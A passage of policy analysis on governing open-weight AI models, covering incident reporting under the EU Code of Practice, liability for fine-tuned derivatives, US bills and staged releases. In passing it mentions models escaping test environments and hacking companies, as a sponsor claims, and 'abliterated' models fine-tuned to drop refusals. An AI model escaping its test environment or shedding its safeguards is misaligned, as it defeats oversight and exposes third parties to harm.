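| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

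The time to report runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not just that the incident occurred. It has to report even without proof if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the available evidence of the model's role. It also includes the signatory's response and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and any related patterns found through monitoring. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years.

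A releaser will often have little of this information. The European Commission allows for that by asking signatories to report to the best of their knowledge and to note any gaps in the report.

Suppose the chat model in the triage case poses systemic risk, and a patient dies after the assistant classes chest pain as not urgent. Five days later, a newspaper names the clinic but doesn't mention the model. The releaser sees the story but has no particular reason to connect it with its own work. Two months after the death, the start-up traces its model's ancestry and writes to the releaser. The releaser then has ten days to report, so it can meet the deadline even if the authorities don't hear from it until about ten weeks after the death. Whether a release modified by others still counts as the releaser's model is a separate question.

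For the final report, the releaser would need the start-up's records of what the patient typed and the assistant answered. With those records and the compressed model, the releaser could try to reproduce the failure and test whether the original model makes the same mistake. Public weights help because investigators can run the same version long after a closed developer might have retired it.

### Whether the awareness trigger rewards not looking

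A developer does not have to report an incident it never learns about. Reporting takes staff time and prompts questions from regulators, so a developer might prefer to learn as little as possible. Releasing open weights makes this easier, because the developer can truthfully say it had no logs to read.

The Code rules out the simplest form of this strategy. Looking for incidents is a duty in itself, so a signatory that ignores news reports and offers no way to report problems breaks Commitment 9 even if it never learns of an incident. According to one of the Code's recitals, relevant information may be lost by the time a signatory hears of an incident, so signatories have to start tracking it earlier. The recital also states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to avoid filing one. Under the rule on reasonable suspicion, a signatory with strong evidence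 also can't wait for certainty.

The objection is more convincing against a releaser that monitors poorly. The Code doesn't set a minimum number of searches, languages or staff. A releaser could put its reporting form on a page that nobody visits, search only English-language news, and take months to read what people send. It would then comply in form only, and would miss incidents that a modest effort would have revealed.

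The AI Office can check for this without knowing who the deployers are. Signatories have to keep track of their processes and decisions for managing systemic risk and provide that information on request. The office could ask how many reports came in, how quickly staff read them, and which sources and languages staff searched. It could then compare the answers with incidents that journalists or researchers had made public. If a releaser had missed several widely reported cases involving its model, a claim of ignorance would be hard to accept.

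A better rule for releasers would still start the deadline when they become aware of an incident, but would specify more clearly how hard they have to look for one. If the deadline ran from the incident itself, the releaser in the triage case would have broken the rule before it could have known that its model was involved. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their search methods, but that isn't enough, because a developer could comply by describing a minimal search.

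### How much closed developers see

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed developers don't know much about how their models are finally used either. The NIST report supports them. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer finds out, through monitoring or from a customer, and tells them. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company may also have promised its business customers privacy. When people use a closed model through a reseller, the reseller may hold the customer accounts and the developer may never see the prompts.

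Even complete logs leave a lot out. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that summarises patterns in conversations with its Claude models, can't establish for certain what a user intended. Logs also stop when the conversation ends, so if a closed developer's model told a patient not to worry and the patient later died, the logs would not show the death. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own servers, but outside evaluators identified the faulty 2025 update.

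| What a developer might want to know | Closed developer | Releaser, for downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of misuse people attempt | Often, from logs | Sometimes, from traces |
| How often they attempt it | Roughly, on its own service | No |
| Which account is responsible | Usually, unless a reseller holds the accounts | No |
| Whether anyone came to harm | Rarely, unless someone reports it | Rarely, unless someone reports it |

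The reply is therefore strongest for incident reporting, because both kinds of developer depend on somebody else to tell them about a death at the clinic, and the awareness trigger suits both. It is much weaker for misuse that shows in the conversation. A closed developer can detect a user who repeatedly asks for help breaking into a hospital's network and close the account before an attack succeeds, which a releaser cannot do even with a reporting form.

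Releasers could narrow the difference for use that runs through inference providers. Under one of the Code's recitals, cooperation with licensees, modifiers and system builders may involve agreements to share information about systemic risk. A releaser could ask the largest providers for monthly counts of each kind of abuse they detect, without prompts or customer names. This would respect most privacy promises and give the releaser some idea of how common each kind of misuse is. The providers would have little reason to agree unless the releaser offered something in return, such as early warning of faults. The counts would also exclude everyone who runs the model on their own machine, including some of the people a releaser would most like to know about.

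## Responsibility for modified versions

A releaser with systemic-risk duties has to report a death at the clinic only if the retrained and compressed model behind the assistant still counts as the releaser's model. The same question arises for documentation, risk mitigation and compensation, and the answer can differ for each duty.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

The law could keep the releaser responsible for every version of its model, pass responsibility to whoever modified the model last, or make each party responsible for its own part. The clinic's assistant could go wrong for several reasons, and the three rules assign blame differently.

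| Source of the fault | Releaser stays responsible | Last modifier takes over | Each answers for its own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model underrates chest pain in Portuguese | Releaser | Person who compressed the model | Releaser |
| The hobbyist's training data contain wrong doses for children | Releaser | Person who compressed the model | Hobbyist |
| Compression ruins an ability that fine-tuning had weakened | Releaser | Person who compressed the model | Both modifiers, in uncertain shares |

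If the releaser stays responsible, patients and regulators have one party they can find, usually the one with the most money. The releaser also has a reason to test how its model behaves after fine-tuning. But the releaser has to answer for wrong doses in a dataset it has never seen, and the hobbyist has little legal reason to check that dataset.

Making whoever last modified the model responsible creates a worse problem, because anyone could then free the releaser from responsibility for the chest-pain fault just by compressing the model. A releaser could ask a friendly company to do this. The new responsible party may be anonymous, may have no money and probably never thought about medicine.

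Holding each party responsible for its own part fits most people's sense of blame, but it requires finding out where the fault arose. Open weights help because an investigator can run the same test on every version. Suppose the original model recognises 96 of 100 Portuguese descriptions of chest pain as urgent, the hobbyist's fine-tuned version 94 and the compressed version 71. Compression looks like the cause, but if compressing the original model directly lowers its score by only two points, the fine-tuning must have made the model more sensitive to compression, and neither modifier caused the failure alone. The start-up is also partly responsible, since it chose this model for patients and could have run the test itself.

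### The Commission's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

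The rule of thumb for training compute (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) shows how high this threshold is. Suppose the releaser's chat model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the hobbyist fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 800 books.

- Original training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP
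- One-third threshold: about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP

The hobbyist would have needed about 120,000 times as much compute to become a provider. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the threshold is a third of the tokens used in the original training, or 12 trillion.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission instead fixes the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The model in the example falls below the systemic-risk presumption, so its fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 70 times lower than the relative threshold, but still about 1,700 times more compute than the hobbyist used. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can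 therefore lower the threshold at which modifiers of its model become providers.

The Commission requires a modifier that crosses the threshold to document only the modification, and the modifier's copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties as well.

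The Commission reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. It admits that few modifications may currently be this large, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule relies on compute, which is a poor measure of lost safety because removing a model's refusals takes very little training. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that someone who strips the safeguards from a dangerous model has changed its systemic risk significantly, but its guidelines give no example of a modifier becoming a provider this way.

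### Who answers below the threshold

Most modifiers take on no provider duties, which leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for their versions. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible even for changes it didn't make. On that reading, a releaser with systemic-risk duties would have to report the death at the clinic even if the hobbyist's data had caused it.

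The releaser would struggle to carry out this responsibility, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to make modifiers report their changes, allow audits, and repay any fines they cause. A company that licenses its model to twenty known customers can negotiate such terms, but an open-weight releaser has nobody to negotiate with. Orrick also warns that added terms could disqualify an open-source licence from its exemption under the Act.

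Orrick also sees a possible exception when a modifier puts the model on the market under its own name, and the hobbyist did upload the medical version under a new name. But the Commission makes a modifier a provider "only if" the model changes significantly, and a new name doesn't change how the model behaves. The Act also defines making a model available as something done in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude the hobbyist.

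The start-up partly fills this gap. As the provider of an AI system for triaging patients, it will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements once they apply, and it has access to the finished model. The gap is wider for derivatives that people run privately or build into lower-risk products, because no one with comparable duties checks them.

Closed developers are less likely to face this problem. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through a developer's own interface as an example. In that case, the developer itself may count as the modifier, but it has the new version on its own servers.

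### Lessons from drugs, aircraft and chemicals

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three ways for policymakers to deal with modifiers. Policymakers could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring tests for new dangerous capabilities. They could require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, through built-in safeguards or limits on what others may change. Or they could issue voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, applies to modifiers, without adding binding rules.

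All three approaches have drawbacks. Modifiers are numerous and may know too little about the underlying model to judge what they have changed. Original developers can't predict every modification, and may restrict useful ones to protect themselves. Guidance alone may leave serious risks in place. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both groups, along with some duties for original developers to reduce modification risks. They also recommend targeted rules for modifiers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

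For open-weight models, the original developer's duties have to take effect before publication, through measures such as testing fine-tuned versions, filtering the training data or withholding the weights. Where these measures fail, there is a stronger case for regulating at least some modifiers than there is with closed models.

Williams and colleagues compare AI with generic drugs, aircraft modifications, and chemicals and food. An American company that sells a generic drug relies largely on the original manufacturer's safety trials and generally has to use the same warning label. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that patients can't sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to strengthen a label that the manufacturers aren't allowed to change. In 2017, California's Supreme Court held that the original manufacturer could be liable for its label even when the patient took a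 generic, though most other American courts have rejected this theory. The Californian approach would suit a fault inherited from the original model, like the one with chest pain in Portuguese. But a generic drug is meant to match the original, so the comparison fits a re-uploaded copy better than a fine-tuned model.

In aviation, a company that designs a major change to someone else's aircraft, such as a different engine, needs a supplemental type certificate and has to keep that change safe, while the original manufacturer remains responsible for its own design. This works because authorities register each aircraft and approve the change before the modified aircraft flies. Nobody keeps such a register of modified AI models, and a hobbyist could hardly afford certification.

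Chemical manufacturers can make misuse harder before a product leaves the factory. For example, producers of industrial alcohol add substances that make it unpleasant or dangerous to drink, so they don't have to know every buyer. Filtering a model's training data works on the same principle, though someone who modifies the model can add the missing material back.

### Foreseeability, control, benefit and cost

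Under negligence law, a developer can be liable for a kind of harm that a careful developer would have foreseen and acted to prevent. A releaser can foresee that some medical versions of its model will go wrong, though not the particular errors in one hobbyist's data. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, even when common practice is laxer, so voluntary standards may already carry legal weight. If so, a releaser that skipped tests of fine-tuned versions couldn't excuse itself by showing that most other releasers skip them too. Foreseeability needs some limit, however, or knife manufacturers would be liable for stabbings, which they can foresee but which courts blame on the attacker.

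Modifiers control the changes they make, which is a reason to hold them responsible for those changes. A releaser can't plead lack of control as a complete defence, because it chose to publish the weights knowing it couldn't take them back. But a carmaker also gives up control when it sells a car, and it isn't responsible if the owner cuts the brake lines.

Another principle is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the resulting harm. In the triage case, the start-up and the inference provider earn money from the assistant, but the hobbyist does not. A large releaser may gain customers for its hosted service, while a university group may gain only citations. Under this principle, the start-up would bear most of the responsibility.

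The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 500 people build medical versions of the chat model, and a test for the chest-pain fault costs €1,000. Testing every version would cost €500,000, but the releaser could find the fault in the original for €1,000. To find faults that the modifiers introduce, the releaser would have to locate and test 500 models it has never seen, while each modifier already has its own. Calabresi's principle therefore supports holding the releaser responsible for inherited faults, and the modifier or the start-up for new ones.

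A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI favours making AI developers liable even for dangers that nobody can prove were foreseeable, because developers "best understand the risks posed by their systems". That reasoning is persuasive for the original model but much less so for a hobbyist's version. The hobbyist and the start-up can examine that version, while the releaser may not know it exists.

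The main objection to releaser liability is that having to pay for harm caused by strangers' changes would end open release. A company that sells access can include the expected cost of claims in its price. If 10,000 deployments each carry an expected liability of €50, a releaser that charges nothing faces €500,000 in expected claims with no income to cover them. An insurer would also find it hard to price a risk from unknown deployers. The objection is strong against making releasers pay for all harm from derivatives, however careful they were, but weaker against a duty to take reasonable care before publication, because the cost of that care doesn't grow with each new derivative.

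Some releasers also oppose heavy duties for modifiers. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* objected to rules that treated a fine-tuned improvement like a powerful new base model. This concern is reasonable when the modifier is a hobbyist. But if lawmakers exempted both releasers and modifiers, the start-up would have to answer for faults that both were better placed to prevent.

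### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to making original developers responsible for derivatives of their models. The legislature passed SB 1047 on 29 August, and Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) noted that the bill focused on the liability of model developers rather than downstream applications. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, which discussed an earlier version of the bill, said that someone who built on a large Llama model would have no duties for the derivative, because Meta would be responsible for the derivative's safety.

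The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new covered model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. That compute threshold was 30% of the minimum for a covered model, close to the Commission's one third, but California set a fixed figure. Below that threshold, the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both the original model and its derivatives from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

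An article in Reason argued that the bill would make developers liable for harmful modifications and lead them to keep models closed. This was partly right. The original developer did have duties for other people's versions, but these required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. The duty to be able to shut models down covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. The article's complaint that the bill offered no concrete guidance on safeguards was more convincing, because a developer releasing a model couldn't tell how much resistance to fine-tuning would count as reasonable.

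Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He criticised it for regulating models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings, so the veto left responsibility for derivatives unresolved.

### Pending bills in Congress

In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, and that experts doubt whether existing US law covers AI agents that act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Several bills in Congress would change the rules on liability or release.

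Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. One criticism of the draft is that it would require a license to publish models and make developers liable for versions that others fine-tune later.

The charge that the SAFE draft amounts to licensing is somewhat overstated. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as having government evaluators test models before deployment, after which a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary blocked it because it seemed unacceptably dangerous. A different bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a licence in the strict sense by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In practice a developer might notice little difference, since under either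 bill it couldn't publish a model first and correct it later.

Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The critics are right about fine-tuned versions if a hobbyist's version still counts as the original developer's model, but mostly wrong if a substantial modification makes the hobbyist its developer. Hashim and colleagues' summary doesn't address modified versions. The liability it describes also fits an agent that breaks into another company's network better than an assistant that gives a patient bad advice.

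*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), published in November with an outline of the bill, sets out the sponsors' case for federal rules. Jacobs argues that companies are writing their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other companies. Maloy wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use, and wants outsiders to check it. This argument is especially strong for open weights, which can't be recalled once released. However, the sponsors' statements don't discuss how to treat those who modify a model. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

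Senate negotiators have discussed a narrower duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September. An open-weight developer could meet this design duty without knowing who deploys its model, but it would need to know whether the duty includes making the model resistant to later fine-tuning.

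The House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report critical incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the draft's defined terms, so the drafters evidently considered modified models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training the chat model in the worked example took about a fourteenth of that. For three years, the draft would override state laws aimed at AI development, but it would preserve common-law claims, so an injured patient could still sue for negligence.

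In October, Trahan proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, a report on harm caused by AI agents, writes that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* similarly describes a draft meant to help injured people claim damages from developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Under both proposals, a releaser's liability would depend on whether "developer" includes the original developer of a model that someone else has turned into an agent.

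The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, partly answers this question. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product. The hobbyist could therefore be liable for the medical version, though the original releaser might remain a developer too. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer may be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but can ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. That rule would work badly for a long open-weight chain, because a clinic could more easily escape a claim if the developer were a rich company than if it were an anonymous hobbyist, even if the clinic had been equally careful in both cases.

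### Product liability in the EU

The one-third rule doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient in Europe, because the European Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for deaths, injuries and some other damage caused by defective products, without proof of negligence. Software now counts as a product, and the directive's recitals mention AI systems.

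In the triage case, the start-up is the manufacturer of the assistant, so it would be liable for a defect even if the defect came from the releaser's model. The patient could also claim against the manufacturer of a defective component, which could include the releaser if a court accepted that a model is a component.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that uploads a model for other researchers would probably qualify for this exclusion. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service might not, even if it releases them under Apache 2.0, because the licence alone doesn't make the activity non-commercial. It is also uncertain whether weights without the training code count as open-source software.

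When the exclusion applies, patients can still claim. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, while the software's developer is not. The start-up has good reason to test a free model thoroughly, because it may be unable to recover compensation from the model's developer.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market also becomes a manufacturer. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. A company that had made the medical version would therefore be liable for wrong doses, but could argue that the chest-pain fault came from the original. This defence is easier to apply to a car with new brakes than to a neural network, because fine-tuning can change every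 weight. Testing both versions may show that the fault existed before the modification, but not that the modification had no effect on it.

These rules probably don't cover the hobbyist, who shared the model for free. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. A patient who wanted compensation from the hobbyist would have to prove under national law that the hobbyist was careless and that this caused the harm, and might know the hobbyist only by a username.

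## Duties of hosting platforms, and gated or staged release

A patient may know the hobbyist in the triage case only by a username, but Hugging Face has an email address for that account, and the inference provider has billing details for the start-up. Lawmakers could give some duties to the companies that already have this information. Releasers could also keep some of it themselves by changing how they release models, for example by checking who downloads the weights or delaying publication.

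### What a hosting platform knows

Hugging Face knows more about the people who upload models than about those who download them. Uploading requires an account, which ties a modifier's models to one another and to an email address. Anyone can download an ordinary public model without logging in, so the platform may have only an IP address and the time of the download. In the triage case, it could write to the hobbyist and the person who compressed the model. It has no dealings with the start-up or the clinic, and it can't see what patients type.

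The platform has content rules, takes reports from users and sometimes removes models. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on abusive forum posts, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere. Many models without safeguards remain on the site. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 that people had openly fine-tuned to lack them. Users and the platform can easily find these models by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests). What the platform should do about them is less clear, because security testers and safety researchers use them too.

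Alibaba's ModelScope operates under Chinese rules that generally require online services to verify the identity of people who publish on them, usually through a phone number. This makes its uploaders easier to trace. But people can download its public models without logging in, so ModelScope probably has little more information about deployers than Hugging Face does.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to act on notices of illegal content and to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. It doesn't require them to search everything they store. A model that underrates chest pain isn't illegal content, so these duties wouldn't help the clinic.

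A duty on platforms to pass on warnings would help more. Hugging Face records each model's declared parent, so it could show the releaser's warning about Portuguese on the page of every derivative that names the chat model, and email the accounts that uploaded those derivatives. The releaser could then reach modifiers without learning their names. Hugging Face would miss derivatives with a blank parent field unless it also compared weights.

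### What an inference provider knows

An inference provider knows nearly as much about its customers as a closed developer knows about its own. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act on misuse.

How much of a model's use a hosting provider can see depends partly on the model's size. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 640 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. At half a byte each they take up 160 gigabytes, still several times what a high-end consumer graphics card holds. Most people who want to use the full model will therefore rent access from a provider. A model with 3 billion parameters can run on a user's own laptop, where no provider can see how they use it.

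Providers and the marketplaces that route requests to them can measure use in a way that releasers can't. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of traffic among its top models in 2026. A releaser with such figures would know how much people use its model through that marketplace, but not what they use it for.

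An inference provider may be able to see prompts without having anyone read them. Amazon's Bedrock service hosts both open-weight and closed models. Customers need an Amazon cloud account, with a phone number and a means of payment, but they don't normally have to explain what they are building. In its 2025 documentation, Amazon described automated abuse detection with no human review of prompts or answers, and promised that the companies whose models it hosts would not see them either. Amazon could therefore cut off a customer for obvious abuse, but the company that released the model would learn nothing from the logs. A law that required inference providers to monitor use would have to specify what they must detect and what they may pass on.

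### Dividing the work along the chain

In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, published guidance that split the work of reducing risk among model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, each group can act in different ways, and each needs its own internal processes because the weights don't come with the original developer's controls.

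In the triage case, the releaser would test the original model and publish its limits. The hobbyist would describe and test the medical version, the platform would handle complaints and removals, and the start-up would check how the finished assistant treats patients. The advantage of this allocation is that nobody needs information about a stranger. But an anonymous hobbyist can ignore guidance, and the start-up then has to do the hobbyist's share as well.

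Tse and colleagues argue that customer checks and usage monitoring "shift outward to distribution platforms and downstream deployers" once the developer no longer controls access. These tasks do shift outward, but not always to the same party. A site that stores model files could check who downloads them but could not monitor how they are used. An inference provider could do both for its own customers. When a company runs a model on its own machines, only that company can monitor its use, which does little to prevent misuse by the company itself.

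Most of this has only been proposed so far. The European Commission's guidelines treat the uploader, not the repository, as the provider of a model, and the US Commerce Department never finalised its proposed reporting rules for cloud services.

### Gated downloads and vetted users

A releaser that gates its model on Hugging Face can approve access requests automatically or one at a time. Either way, it receives the requester's username and email address, and it can ask for more, such as an employer or an intended use. It can later withdraw approval, but that only blocks further downloads.

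Meta's first Llama model shows how quickly a stricter gate can fail. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers and reviewed their applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a public file-sharing link to the weights. After that, Meta's list of approved researchers no longer included everyone who had the model.

People can get around Meta's later gates without a leak, because its newer licences allow redistribution. Groups such as Unsloth and Nous Research have posted copies of Llama models that people can download without filling in Meta's form. A developer that gates a model but lets others redistribute it therefore has a list only of people who downloaded it before copies appeared or who chose to use the official form anyway.

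For more dangerous models, some researchers want gates that effectively restrict access. CFG's *Can Open Weight Models Ever Be Safe?* suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. A contract could forbid those users from sharing the files, and a unique fingerprint in each copy could help identify who leaked it. This might work for years with ten vetted recipients, but with 5,000, even a 0.1% chance of a leak from each makes at least one leak about 99% likely.

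Tse and colleagues also describe early research on encrypting a model's parameters and keeping the keys in the graphics chips, so that the model would run only after authorised decryption. This could let a releaser control the model after download, which gated release does not. Nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier-scale model, and it would remove much of what people want from open weights, including the assurance that no supplier can switch the model off.

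### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, having trained it to find software vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Z.AI tested.

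The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners tried the model first, in controlled settings. Wider access followed, including through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the hosted model. The company released the weights last, on 4 September, under the permissive MIT licence.

In the first stage, the API gave Z.AI customer accounts and logs, so it knew who its users were and could see and stop what they did. After 4 September it could do this only for users of its own service, a limit it had acknowledged in its announcement.

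*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the ongoing ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Within days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with such skills.

The benefit of the delay depends on how defenders used it. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. A software maintainer who fixed a flaw during those three weeks benefited, as did a company that installs updates every week. A hospital that updates its systems twice a year was no better protected on 4 September than on 14 August. Tse and colleagues present the release as good practice, but Z.AI co-wrote their framework, which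 doesn't report what the partners found or whether any finding could have stopped publication.

### Thinking Machines' plan for staged access

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American company Thinking Machines in July 2026, proposes a more general scheme. Trusted defenders would get early access to a hosted model so that they could find weaknesses and patch systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the company published any weights, so that the company could study patterns of misuse that might appear once the controls were removed.

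With hosted fine-tuning, the altered weights stay on the host's servers. Thinking Machines concedes that this allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but the host can still monitor customers and revoke their access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning as a release stage.

| Form of release | What the releaser gains | How long it lasts |
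|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Identity and contact for the first downloader, as far as the details are true | Until someone re-uploads the weights |
| Download for vetted users | Checked identity, contact and contractual promises | Until one copy leaks |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Identity, contact, observation and control | For all use until the weights are public, then only for the hosted service |
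| Public API or hosted fine-tuning | Contact, observation and control; identity as far as account checks go | The same |
| Full weights | Public traces of use, and contact with those who come forward | No end point |

A monitored stage can also help a releaser find faults unrelated to attackers. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one medical conversation out of 10,000. If people hold 30,000 such conversations with the hosted version before the weights come out, the chance that the fault appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000, or about 95%, though someone still has to notice it. With 3,000 conversations the chance is only 26%, so a brief stage with few users mostly reveals common faults.

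Thinking Machines released its own model Inkling without going through the whole sequence. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, while the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing. The company justified the release with internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a study of copies fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and concluded that Inkling would add no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

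Stronger models will bring harder decisions, and the company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving them from one stage to the next. It says the stages need not end in publication, but without a published rule for when to stop, outsiders can't tell whether a staged release might stop short of publication or is only delaying it.

### Export controls and other chokepoints

Governments have looked for points in the AI supply chain where a rule could still be effective. A US rule issued in January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the Commerce Department isn't enforcing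 the control on weights.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models applied to a hosted service. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department treated remote access to a model as a controlled release of technology, although it had consistently held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the question of whether remote access can be controlled this way as unsettled. If the new interpretation stands, it could also apply to American companies that host other developers' open models for foreign customers.

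In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but "only at the right chokepoints". The Anthropic case suggests that a chokepoint works only if the company there knows the fact the rule depends on, which in that case was each user's nationality.

For open weights, the candidates differ in what they can catch.

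- **Publication.** A government can review a model while its weights are still in one place. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews for apparently leaving these models out.
- **Hosting.** Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes reported American options that include trade restrictions on Chinese developers and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.
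- **Chips.** Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's Proposals for Regulating Open AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants tighter chip export controls, together with mandatory safety testing of sufficiently powerful models.

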